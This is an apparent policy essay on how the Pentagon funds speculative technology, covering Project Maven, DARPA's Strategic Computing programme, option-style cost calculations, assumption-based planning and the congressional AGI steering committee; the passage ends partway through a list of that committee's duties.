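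Officials credited the purchase with saving thousands of lives, but in 2012 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued from Army casualty records that mine-resistant vehicles had protected soldiers no better than armoured vehicles costing about a third as much. Other analysts disputed the comparison. Within a few years the Army was scrapping thousands of the mine-resistant vehicles because they were too heavy for much of what it expected to do next. The officials who had resisted the purchase were right that the vehicles would not suit the next war, but they should not have treated that as decisive while bombs were killing Marines in the current one.

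Gates also had to fight for surveillance drones. In April 2008 he told Air Force officers that getting more surveillance aircraft to the war zones had been "like pulling teeth". By then the armed forces had more than 5,000 drones, 25 times as many as in 2001, but most were small. Commanders wanted more of the large Predators, which could watch one place for most of a day. Gates set up a task force to get round the usual process, and by 2011 the Air Force was keeping about 50 Predators and larger Reapers in the air around the clock. He had met the same reluctance as director of the CIA in 1992, when the Air Force would not share the cost of a pilotless aircraft.

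In July 2026 Hegseth also bypassed the services by putting all drone programmes under one manager who reports to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* describes drones as "the most consequential battlefield innovation of this generation". Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, presented the change as part of a push to field weapons faster. American forces had already used drones for decades, yet putting them under a single manager still took an order from the secretary.

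Haelig and Sheers make a modern version of Gates's complaint. They argue that a long preference for development over purchases has left American forces smaller and older, and facing a period of weakness against China before the next generation of weapons arrives. They report that China takes seven years on average to field a new weapon. According to the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* (2025), the Pentagon requested $179.1 billion for research and development for fiscal 2026, not far short of the $205.2 billion for buying equipment.

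### Future versions of familiar equipment

The complaints that the services are too attached to the present and too attached to the future could both be right if the services favour future versions of what they already own. That preference would work against a truck that troops need this year and against a technology that no existing branch would operate.

| Case | What officials resisted | What they wanted to fund |
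|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps, 2005 to 2007 | Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq | A lighter successor to the Humvee |
| Air Force, 1992 to 2008 | Surveillance drones | Advanced crewed aircraft, above all the F-22 fighter |
| An unnamed service, after 2021 | Upkeep of a system for an urgent need | Its own long-term modernisation |

Gates pointed out in February 2008 that the F-22 had not flown a single mission in Iraq or Afghanistan, yet the Air Force wanted roughly twice as many as the Pentagon planned to buy. In interviews by Letts and colleagues, officials at an unnamed service described a system that commanders had needed urgently. The Pentagon spent about $25.7 million on it from fiscal 2018 to 2021. The service had expected to keep the system in use until fiscal 2025, but stopped paying for it once the need lost its urgent status. Officials there called it "a short-term band-aid solution".

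The Army's original "night court" of 2018 also fits. Army leaders moved about $30 billion over five years from existing programmes to new ones, which is the reverse of present bias. But the new programmes included a longer-range gun, a new armoured vehicle and new helicopters, all of which would go to branches that already had older versions.

The fiscal 2027 research request likewise gives more than five times as much to improving fielded or approved systems as to all of science and technology, up from about two and a half times in fiscal 2026. The larger category also includes many classified programmes, some of which may be entirely new, and much of the increase depends on the special budget law. Even so, a large research budget does not show that an organisation is planning far ahead.

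Reese and Phillips-Levine, in *Future Visions and Planned Obsolescence*, give one reason the preference persists. On paper, the Joint Chiefs' planning system covers both the near and long term, with separate work on using the force (up to three years ahead), developing it (two to seven years) and designing it (five to 15 years). But once a weapon becomes a programme of record, they write, officials are tempted to stop checking whether it would still work against an adversary, because so much money and time has gone into it. That check becomes more necessary the longer a weapon spends in development.

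The explanation does not cover every case. When Congress protects old fighters from cuts, it is defending existing equipment, not a future version. Uncrewed fighters received funding even though they are unfamiliar to the Air Force. But they were an easier case than most, because they will fly beside crewed fighters and the service can present them as part of its next generation of aircraft. An advocate for a speculative technology should therefore expect the toughest competition from the next model of something the service already has. Supporters of that model can also promise a better future, and they already include pilots or tank crews.

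### Whether the budget process causes the valley of death

Many people in the defence industry blame the budget process for the "valley of death" between a working prototype and equipment in use. The commission that Congress created to reform the process asked George Mason University to check whether this was true. Letts and colleagues did the study, which the Naval Postgraduate School supported and published. They asked whether the Pentagon passes over better ideas to continue worse ones, and whether the budget process is a significant reason.

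Letts and colleagues answered yes to both questions, with reservations. The five-year plans tend to give priority to existing programmes. One interviewee said that the services rarely cut even a failing programme because they hope it will "deliver something, someday". One organisation was waiting for the next budget cycle because its current programmes had left no room for a new design. But the researchers also concluded that people in defence often exaggerate the effect of the budget process, which was one cause of failure among many.

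Their cases show some of the other causes. The Army had planned light, medium and heavy versions of a robotic combat vehicle, but trials with soldiers led it to concentrate on a single chassis. One participant saw no problem with the budget process. The TITAN ground station had $298.9 million planned for purchases in fiscal 2024, but its managers found that they needed more development first and moved the money with Congress's agreement. The change added 18 to 20 months to the competition between two companies, including about a third for the government to choose a winner.

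Funding can even come too soon. In 2019 Congress gave the Navy an extra $42 million to buy a prototype uncrewed vessel four years before regular production was due to begin. The boat, which one interviewee called an "orphan child", had no long-term budget, cost estimate or contract arrangements in place.

The uncrewed fighter programme progressed most smoothly. Participants credited Kendall's support and a broad budget line that let managers move money between related projects. One believed theirs was the only programme in its group whose requests were all met.

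These findings are useful, but they cover programmes that were doing fairly well. All six efforts still existed when the researchers chose them, partly for their importance. A study of survivors can show that projects can cross the valley, but not how many failed there or why. Most of the interviewees also worked for the government, and people who have learned to manage a system may judge it more kindly than those who failed in it. The findings support the conclusion that a programme with a powerful patron can get through the budget process, but a speculative technology seldom has such a patron.

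### Project Maven

A speculative technology can also avoid competing with current needs if it solves a problem that commanders have today. By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's effort to address this, said that hiring another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

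Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he first argued that the Pentagon had to adopt AI much faster, but he gave the team a narrow first task. It was to field software that would find and classify objects in drone video, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The team would label images to train the software, obtain the computers to run it, and add the results to equipment already in service, in 90-day cycles. The first version covered 38 classes of object.

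The team started with six people. Its tools were in use against ISIS within months, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. That early use helped the project continue after its founders left. Work left office in July 2017, less than three months after he signed the memo. Google, one of the contractors, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees protested.

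Maven gradually became much bigger. The data company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of information on a shared map, tracks targets and recommends weapons against them.

| When | Step | Size |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Founding of the project | Six staff |
| Fiscal 2020 | Budget request | $221.2 million |
| May 2024 | Five-year contract with Palantir | Up to $480 million |
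| May 2025 | Higher limit on that contract | Nearly $1.3 billion |
| January 2026 | Before the war with Iran | About 50,000 users |
| September 2026 | During the conflict | More than 100,000 users |
| Fiscal 2027 | Request for joint command software | More than $2 billion, including over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven |

The Pentagon did not foresee this. Its 2020 request, in the Department of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*, projected only about $45 million a year from 2021 to 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the budget line that now pays for Maven had $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion a year until 2031. That line also covers other software, so these sums are not strictly comparable with the 2020 projection.

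Maven gained more from its users than from any forecast. The 2024 contract covered thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

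Project Maven was popular, but it did not get secure funding quickly. In 2022 an official complained that Congress was holding up the project's transfer to new owners (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg did not direct that Maven become a programme of record until 9 March 2026, almost nine years after the founding memo. He gave officials until the end of September to finish the change. Much of the money has not yet arrived because of the stopgap law in force since October.

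There is less evidence that Maven works well than that people want it. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the AI chief credits it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure comes from the official in charge of the system and measures speed. It does not show how many of the targets were the right ones, or how many strikes would have happened without the software. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official said that such a rushed transition had probably left security flaws.

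Unlike many speculative technologies, Maven could also be useful before it was reliable. Software that recognised objects in pictures was already in commercial use in 2017, and a version that made mistakes could still save an analyst some time, so commanders could use it early and ask for more. A uranium bomb needs a full critical mass to explode, and a quantum computer must reach a certain size before it can break a given encryption key. Until such technologies reach that threshold, any use has to come from a by-product, such as power from a reactor or calculations for chemists.

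A by-product can attract money without bringing the main aim closer, as coatings and sensors did in nanotechnology. Maven's users also steered it towards their own needs, from labelling video to choosing weapons. A planner who takes this route should reserve some money, which users cannot redirect, for the original question. DARPA's broad budget lines are one possible source.

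## Choosing between watching, a small bet and a full programme

A planner who has protected some money for a speculative technology still has to decide how much to commit. Watching, seed projects and dedicated programmes differ mainly in how much an organisation spends before it knows whether the technology works, and in how fast it can move afterwards.

Watching a technology or funding a seed project keeps open the choice of a dedicated programme, much as an *option* gives an investor the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The option costs a small sum, which is all the investor loses if the share price falls. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) describes a proposal to value flexibility in weapons as investors value options.

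### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of working. A dedicated programme would cost $2 billion and yield $15 billion of military value if the technology works. The organisation could instead spend $20 million on watching, enough for five analysts at $250,000 each a year for 16 years, and start the programme only after a reliable signal that the technology will work. The late start would reduce the yield to $11 billion. Or it could spend $100 million on seed projects, which would give it test results and trained people, and wait for the same signal. The programme would then yield $14 billion.

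| Choice | Paid before the answer is known | Yield if the technology works | Expected value, in $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching | 0.02 | 11 | 0.1 × (11 − 2) − 0.02 = 0.88 |
| Seed projects | 0.1 | 14 | 0.1 × (14 − 2) − 0.1 = 1.10 |
| Programme now | 2 | 15 | 0.1 × 15 − 2 = −0.50 |

Seed projects come out best, even at a generous price of $100 million, which would pay for 50 of the Army's $2 million small-business awards. Starting the programme now comes out worse than ignoring the technology. These figures are undiscounted, and discounting would weaken the case for the immediate programme most, because its full cost comes at the start.

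Compared with watching, starting now gains $4 billion if the technology works, because the programme is not late, and wastes $2 billion if it does not. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected gain is $0.4 billion and the expected waste is $1.8 billion. Starting now beats watching only if the chance of success is above 33 per cent.

To make a case for hurrying, an advocate therefore has to show that a delay would lose more of the technology's value. If the technology would be worth $30 billion instead of $15 billion but a delay would still cost $4 billion, watching has the same advantage over an immediate programme as before.

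The next table changes one assumption at a time. All values are in billions of dollars.

| Change | Watching | Seed projects | Programme now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1.10 | −0.50 |
| The chance of success is 70 per cent | 6.28 | 8.30 | 8.50 |
| The organisation misses half of all signals | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| A technology that will fail gives a false signal three times in ten | 0.34 | 0.56 | −0.50 |
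| A rival moves fast, so late starts yield only 3 after watching and 10 after seed projects | 0.08 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| Managers can tell after spending 0.5 that the technology will fail, and they stop | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.85 |

Missed signals matter most when the technology is fairly likely to work. If watchers catch every signal, starting now is better than watching only when the chance of success is above 33 per cent. If they miss half the signals, that threshold falls to 19 per cent. At a 25 per cent chance of success, watching is worse than starting now if watchers miss more than about one signal in five.

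The last row shows how much a programme gains if its managers can stop it early, much as the British bomb committee proposed in 1941. But the value of 0.85 depends on managers actually stopping the programme, and the services rarely cut even one that is failing.

Seed projects are the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. On the original figures, ignoring the technology is best when the chance is below about 0.2 per cent, watching is best from there to 2.7 per cent, seed projects are best from 2.7 to 63 per cent, and an immediate programme is best above that. A planner who cannot tell whether the chance is 5 or 50 per cent can therefore still choose seed projects. But the range depends on how much time the early research saves. If it raised the yield of a late start only from 11 to 12, seed projects would be best between 8 and 38 per cent.

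### Rivals, secrecy, staff and self-made progress

A rival can raise the cost of delay, as the table shows, but planners should count only the harm that an early start would prevent. If a rival's weapon would do $10 billion of damage whether the American programme began this year or in five years, that $10 billion is no reason to begin now. Sarma and colleagues note that failing to prepare causes vivid harm that people can trace to a decision, while the costs of preparing too early are spread out and slow to appear. They warn that planners can use this difference to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

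Secrecy makes signals less reliable, as it did with the Soviet bomb. Planners who watch a secret foreign project should assume they will miss many signals, and perhaps fund some research of their own to learn which materials and instruments such a project would need.

The sums also count only the $2 billion cost of a programme, but money cannot immediately supply people who know the field. The $11 billion yield after watching depends on engineers being available when the signal comes. If they are all working elsewhere, the programme will start even later. Seed projects keep a few specialists in practice, which may be worth more than the projects' results. An immediate programme, by contrast, can take the best people away from work that is more likely to succeed. Sarma and colleagues point out that stopping and restarting is also costly, because research programmes take years to mature.

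The calculation's weakest assumption may be that the technology has the same 10 per cent chance whatever the organisation does. A large programme can improve that chance. If it doubled the chance to 20 per cent, starting now would be worth $1 billion, almost as much as the seed projects. Expectations can have a similar effect. Gordon Moore's observation that chips improved at a steady rate became an industry target, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as Sarma and colleagues recount.

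Watching a technology works best when somebody else is paying to develop it. Quantum computers have civilian uses and commercial investors, so the Pentagon would see some advances even if it spent nothing. A technology with only military uses may not advance if every possible sponsor waits for signs of progress before funding it.

### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

DARPA took the opposite course with artificial intelligence in 1983. Its Strategic Computing programme set out to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason, running at ten billion instructions per second. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the programme, uses DARPA's own accounts to put the cost at just over $1 billion.

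Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the plan as a pyramid. Better chip-making and shared equipment at the bottom would support new computer designs, which would run AI software, which would make intelligent machines possible at the top. Kahn wanted to see where the research led, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for products with deadlines, so the plan also promised three applications. According to *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA intended them to appeal to the armed services: a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy.

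Strategic Computing was an unusually demanding early commitment. DARPA promised a vehicle before anybody had the software it needed to interpret camera images. That software needed faster computers, which in turn needed new chips.

| Part of the programme | What happened |
|---|---|
| Army vehicle | DARPA cancelled it by the summer of 1988; a research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University continued |
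| Pilot's associate | It produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it |
| Navy battle management | By 1987 the Pacific Fleet's headquarters could do in 90 minutes planning work that had taken its staff 15 hours |
| Speech and language software | It met or exceeded the 1983 goals; one system recognised 1,000 words with 95 per cent accuracy by 1987 |
| General-purpose expert systems, meant to apply specialists' rules in any field | Researchers could not combine the parts into one working system |
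| Parallel computers, which split a task among many processors | Several reached users, but they were hard to program, and the maker of the best-known one later left the hardware business |

DARPA also estimated in 1988 that the programme had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science. Secrecy made some of the work harder. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who built a planning system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* had no security clearances, so they developed it with false data and had to guess what the Navy's real data looked like.

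### Why DARPA cut the programme back

The first large cuts followed a 1985 deficit law and had little to do with results. The law forced reductions across the government, and because President Reagan exempted his missile defence programme, other defence research lost more. The managers of the parallel computers had hoped for $40 million in 1986 but received $24 million.

The next cuts were deliberate. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, compared DARPA's approach to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it whatever the current. He preferred to act like a surfer, watching for a promising wave and riding it. He believed that AI was possible in principle, but that computers were still too slow and existing methods did not work on larger problems. He said more money would not help, because "if you don't have the idea, you can't create it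 by a crash program". Between 1987 and 1989 the office's budget for AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million to less than $31 million.

Schwartz moved what he could to parallel computing, which he thought was about to take off. He was not neutral, since he had worked on a parallel computer at New York University and had sought Strategic Computing money for it. DARPA had also paid for many of the machines that made parallel computing look promising by 1987. If the office had been waiting since 1983 instead of funding such work, it would have had less progress to build on.

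Congress wanted to see products. DARPA drafted a plan for a second phase in 1989 but never released it, and the remaining money went increasingly to high-performance computing. The agency never formally explained to Congress what had happened to the original goal. Congress's auditors noticed the change in 1993, but lawmakers did not ask for a full account.

### Whether it failed

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", because its parts never came together as intelligent machines. They contrast it with the Apollo spacecraft, whose engineers had most of the components in hand or within reach. Strategic Computing's researchers still had to invent theirs, and no schedule could guarantee that the inventions would arrive in the right order. Even so, Roland and Shiman think the programme probably spent its money as well as any government research programme.

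DARPA commissioned their book and then withdrew its support, and they never got full access to the agency's records. They found little sign that anyone was hiding anything, but their account of why officials made particular decisions relies heavily on interviews and on papers that former staff had kept at home.

Supporters can point to DART, a logistics program so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that it is said to have repaid everything spent on AI during those years. Roland and Shiman report the claim without a calculation, so it is weak evidence. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book on Gwern.net, suggests that many of the goals were premature. That fits Schwartz's complaint about slow computers and the history of neural networks, which he began to fund on a small scale while cutting other AI work. Neural networks needed more than two decades of faster computers and larger datasets before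 they dominated the field.

Others object that the money displaced other research. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support during the same years, and wonders what might have happened if Strategic Computing had backed networking instead of AI. DARPA's networking manager had kept his field out of the programme to avoid the publicity. But because the Web needed hardly any money, it is poor evidence that a billion dollars would have produced it sooner.

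DARPA's Strategic Computing programme failed to deliver what it promised in 1983, but it did reasonably well as a set of research bets, which DARPA could have made without promising a robotic vehicle. Stephen Squires, who managed the work on parallel computers, gave new ideas small budgets and increased them only as the machines proved scalable. His part of the programme became its most visible success. The comparison is imperfect, because chips were getting faster every year anyway and speech recognition succeeded without his method. It still suggests that DARPA could have had much of the benefit by increasing its funding in steps.

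### Danzig's case for preparing to be wrong

Raising the stakes in steps also limits the damage from a bad forecast. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thinks planners should routinely expect bad forecasts. He accepts that people will always make predictions and that better methods can help. But long-term security forecasts combine technology, politics and the choices of adversaries, so they will often fail, and timing is harder to predict than the event itself. He thinks it is sensible to examine several possible futures, but that the real one may not be among them.

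Danzig recommends making decisions faster, because a shorter gap between the decision to build something and its delivery leaves less of the future to predict. He also recommends that managers delay some choices within a programme, such as which software to use, until they know more. He wants factories that can switch products, equipment that adapts to new uses, and more short-lived equipment, which the forces would replace before it is badly out of date.

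Planners who cannot improve their forecasts may still be able to respond faster. In the worked example, if faster contracting raised the yield of a late start from $11 billion to $13 billion, watching would be worth $1.08 billion, almost as much as the seed projects.

Some responses hardly depend on a forecast. Danzig describes systems that test the air for a fixed list of germs and would miss a newly engineered one. He suggests regularly testing the blood of police officers and firefighters for early signs of infection, since any germ used as a weapon has to make people ill. A cluster of unusual results would reveal an attack even if nobody had predicted the germ.

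His last proposal is to start more programmes than the Pentagon can afford to finish, compare them and stop the weakest. Twenty sets of seed projects at $100 million each would cost as much as the single programme in the example. If each of the 20 technologies had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, two would work on average, and the set's expected value would be $22 billion. With enough money for only one follow-on programme, the expected value drops to about $8.5 billion. An organisation that funds many seed projects therefore also needs to budget for follow-on programmes for those that succeed.

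Danzig draws much of his evidence from well-chosen examples. He praises the B-52 bomber for taking on missions its designers had not imagined, but its adaptability became clear only after decades of use. He concedes that the Pentagon lacks a good way to measure adaptability in advance. Competition also produces visible losers, which officials may have to defend against charges of waste. His argument is strongest where flexibility costs little, as in early research, which is much cheaper to duplicate than a bomber.

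### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed a more systematic way to prepare for failed forecasts when the Army asked for help with plans reaching 30 years ahead. The Soviet Union collapsed during the work, and with it the assumptions behind much of American defence planning. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from a plan that already exists and ask what would have to be true for it to work. The method has five steps:

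1. List the important assumptions, meaning those that would force a significant change of plan if they were wrong.
2. Identify which of them could plausibly fail within the years the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which try to make an assumption hold or, if the planners would prefer it, fail.
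5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title, calls the assumptions that matter most "load-bearing".

A good signpost has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues considered the assumption that the United States, not the United Nations, would act as the world's policeman, and decided that even UN intervention in three of the next four conflicts would not settle whether the assumption still held. Technology is often easier to judge, because a weapon has to go through demonstrations and tests before it enters service.

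The most striking example comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet gas to 35 per cent of their market, and better relations with Moscow could end that limit. Shell's planners worked out which Soviet politicians and economists might lead a reform, and Mikhail Gorbachev was on their list before he came to power. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, one of those planners, and planners are more likely to write about a signpost that worked than one that failed.

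Dewar and colleagues also give a test of whether an action can wait. The planner asks whether there will be warning that an assumption is failing, and whether the organisation could then respond in time. The cases on the right are illustrations from the technologies discussed so far, except the camouflage, which is one of Danzig's examples.

| Will there be warning? | Could the organisation respond in time? | Decision | A case that fits |
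|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wait | Molecular manufacturing in 2006, if several difficult experiments had to come first |
| Yes | No | Act now | The atomic bomb in 1941: spies might have seen a German plant, but the American effort took three and a half years |
| No | Yes | Wait | The wrong camouflage on vehicles sent to an unexpected war |
| No | No | Act now | Encryption for secrets that must last 25 years |

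The test works for hedging as well as shaping. Planners need an honest estimate of how long their response will take, but they do not need a date for the technology's arrival. For the Army in 1993, even an immediate decision could not affect spending for two years.

The evidence for the method is limited. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a planning method in the short term, so they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. They call it a success by that standard, but they are assessing a method they invented. They also warn that it works less well on tentative plans, which have not yet forced anyone to make hard choices. A technology on a watch list often has no plan at all, so the planner should first write down how a late start would work, then look for the assumptions behind that plan.

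### Keeping a watch from turning into neglect

Watching is easy to approve because it costs so little, and just as easy to forget. An analyst who follows 40 subjects may not have opened a particular file for years, although the organisation still says it is watching. To prevent this, each file needs a named owner, signposts, a review date and a prepared response. For molecular manufacturing in 2006, a useful file might have looked like this invented one:

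| Entry | Molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|
| Owner | One named scientist at the Air Force's research laboratory, with a named deputy |
| Main assumption | No country will be able to build useful objects to an atomic design within ten years |
| Signposts | A laboratory places 100,000 atoms with fewer than ten errors, and a second laboratory repeats the result; a foreign government funds a complete system |
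| Who looks for them | Air Force scientists for the laboratory results; intelligence analysts for the foreign project |
| Review | Once a year, before work begins on the next five-year plan, and within 60 days of any signpost |
| Prepared response | A draft $2 million contract to test the result and estimate the cost of a programme |
| Reason to reduce attention | No improvement in the error rate for ten years |

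The owner can leave some signposts for others to monitor. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to find the organisation best placed to monitor each one and to check that it can do so. The National Research Council's warning method likewise left much of the collection to other agencies. But the owner still has to notice when those agencies stop reporting. A deputy is important because the owner may change jobs before any signpost appears.

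A file needs both signposts and a review date. With signposts alone, an organisation may miss a technology that advances in steps too small to count as signposts. If it relies only on the review date, it may learn of a breakthrough and not consider it until its next meeting 11 months later. Danzig similarly wants the Pentagon to add an event-driven process to its date-driven one for buying weapons.

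Preparing the response in advance shortens the delay after a signal. A draft contract takes a few weeks to write, but larger responses take much longer. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments must build some of these before they know they will need them. Their example is support for workers who lose their jobs to AI, which can take years to legislate and administer.

Even a clear signal may not change policy. Sarma and colleagues caution against treating AI milestones as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a government response. AI systems had already passed professional examinations, achieved top scores on tests designed to challenge them for years, and spread quickly among consumers, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Officials find it hard to choose thresholds in advance, experts dispute what a milestone means once it is reached, and the right response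 depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore see signposts mainly as a way to organise regular assessment.

This is good evidence that milestones do not produce decisions by themselves. It is weaker evidence about signposts with a prepared response, because governments had generally not agreed beforehand what they would do when an AI system passed a bar examination. Still, an organisation that sees a signal and does nothing is no better off than one that missed it. In the worked example, ignoring half of all signals would cut the value of watching from $0.88 billion to $0.43 billion, however good the analysts were.

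When a signpost is reached, a sensible rule would require an official with money to spend to fund, change or reject the prepared response within 60 days. An official who rejects it would give the reason in writing and name the event that would reopen the question.

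## Judging a decision still being made: artificial general intelligence

The Pentagon has not decided how much attention artificial general intelligence (AGI) deserves. Its scientific advisers recommended modest research funding in January 2017. Congress reopened the question in December 2025 by ordering senior defence officials to study AGI, and their report is due on 31 January 2027. Planners today are in much the same position as the British bomb committee of 1941, which had to judge a weapon before anyone could test it.

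### JASON's study of 2016

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office seemed keen to fund AGI. It wrote that "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence" and asked JASON, the panel that had found the hafnium bomb implausible, whether the field was ready. JASON replied in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

JASON's task was to explain the technology behind recent advances in AI, say how it might relate to AGI, and identify what basic research the Pentagon should support. The study covered only unclassified basic research, and officials did not brief the panel on weapons in development or programmes of record. The task did not include estimating when AGI might arrive or what a rival might do with it.

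Apart from the two officials who requested the study, 15 people briefed the panel over three days. Nine came from universities, five from government research bodies and one from Google. Six gave talks with general or human-level intelligence in the title, so the panel heard from people who took the idea seriously. It heard much less from companies. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, is on the list of speakers, though both were openly trying to build AGI by then. JASON found that only large organisations with huge datasets and many graphics processors could do much of the leading research.

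The research office had asked four questions:

| Question | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs that a machine would need to acquire knowledge of many kinds? | "Generally speaking, no"; AI was still advancing one field at a time |
| Can they build elements of general reasoning, planning and problem-solving? | AI could handle some open settings, such as city driving, but without elements of general intelligence |
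| Do they understand social thinking well enough to build machines that people trust and that understand their users' goals? | No on trust; considerable potential on users' goals |
| Can people trust AI agents and check that they behave correctly? | Methods of checking were immature |

The recent progress came from neural networks with many layers, trained on large sets of labelled examples. A network trained on pictures could recognise pictures and do little else. JASON therefore expected the technology to affect AGI "only modestly" and saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

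It recommended that the Pentagon's AGI research portfolio be "modest", without giving a sum. It described AI that helps people do their jobs as much more promising and deserving of significant support. It also recommended that the Pentagon employ people who could follow the fastest-moving parts of AI, and that it fund basic research in those areas.

### Whether the advice was reasonable

JASON recommended a mixture of watching and seed projects on the ladder of attention, which the evidence of 2016 supported. A large AGI programme would have had no agreed design to build. The titles of the speakers' talks suggest several competing approaches, including deep learning, "cognitive architecture" and "software social organisms". Managers choosing one in 2017 could easily have chosen wrongly.

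The panel's technical forecast was much less successful, because neural networks turned out to be the main route towards general abilities. In June 2017, five months after the panel's report, Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that most leading language models have used since. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task.

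In its pages on technological surprise, JASON had already described "attention", which at the time often meant using a simple network to find the interesting parts of an image and a more complex one to classify them. The transformer depends on a related mechanism that works out which words in a text are relevant to one another. Few people in 2016 would have guessed how important that idea would become, so the panel deserves little criticism for not foreseeing it.

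A stronger objection concerns how JASON recognised progress. It noted that people had long thought the board game Go required general intelligence, until a neural network mastered it, and that the boundary between existing AI and AGI kept moving as AI succeeded. If observers stop counting an ability as general once a machine has it, they will see no signs of AGI however fast the machines improve.

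The report called AGI "not currently a rapidly advancing area" but did not name an event that should make the Pentagon look again. A suitable event would have been a single program doing ten unrelated tasks well without separate training. Researchers would have reached that point around 2020, and officials could then have asked for a second study. The modest funding was a sensible choice for 2017, but without a named event or a review date, the Pentagon had no particular reason to revisit that choice when the main assumption failed.

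### From the 2021 commission to section 1535

Congress had meanwhile created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended that by 2025 the armed forces be "AI-ready" and spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. Most of its proposals concerned AI that existed or seemed close. It also proposed a committee of top defence and intelligence officials to steer work on emerging technology.

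Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed a similar committee for AGI in July 2025. Congress included a revised version in section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The table compares Rounds's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), with the final text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
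|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Money | Consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Estimate broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making, and ways for people to override AI |
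| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Report and closing date | 31 January 2027 and 31 December 2027 | The same |

The final version is more careful about risk and less specific about AGI. When the final version appeared, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI would match people on *any* task. Rounds had required AGI to match people only on *most* cognitive tasks, a standard that AI could meet years earlier. Committee members who never choose between these definitions could disagree about when AGI will arrive without noticing that they are predicting different things.

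Congress gave them a way round the problem by requiring their policy to cover AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, whether or not anybody calls those systems AGI. But each new model counts as existing once it is released. A policy written for the next model would therefore need a fixed description of what that model can do. Otherwise the policy's boundary would keep moving, as it did in JASON's study.

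### The committee and the budget calendar

The law names 13 members. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. The others are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office. The secretary can add more. They have six duties:

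- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than today's, and for reducing its risks;
- analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, over several time horizons;
- assess where rivals are heading, including any pursuit of AGI;
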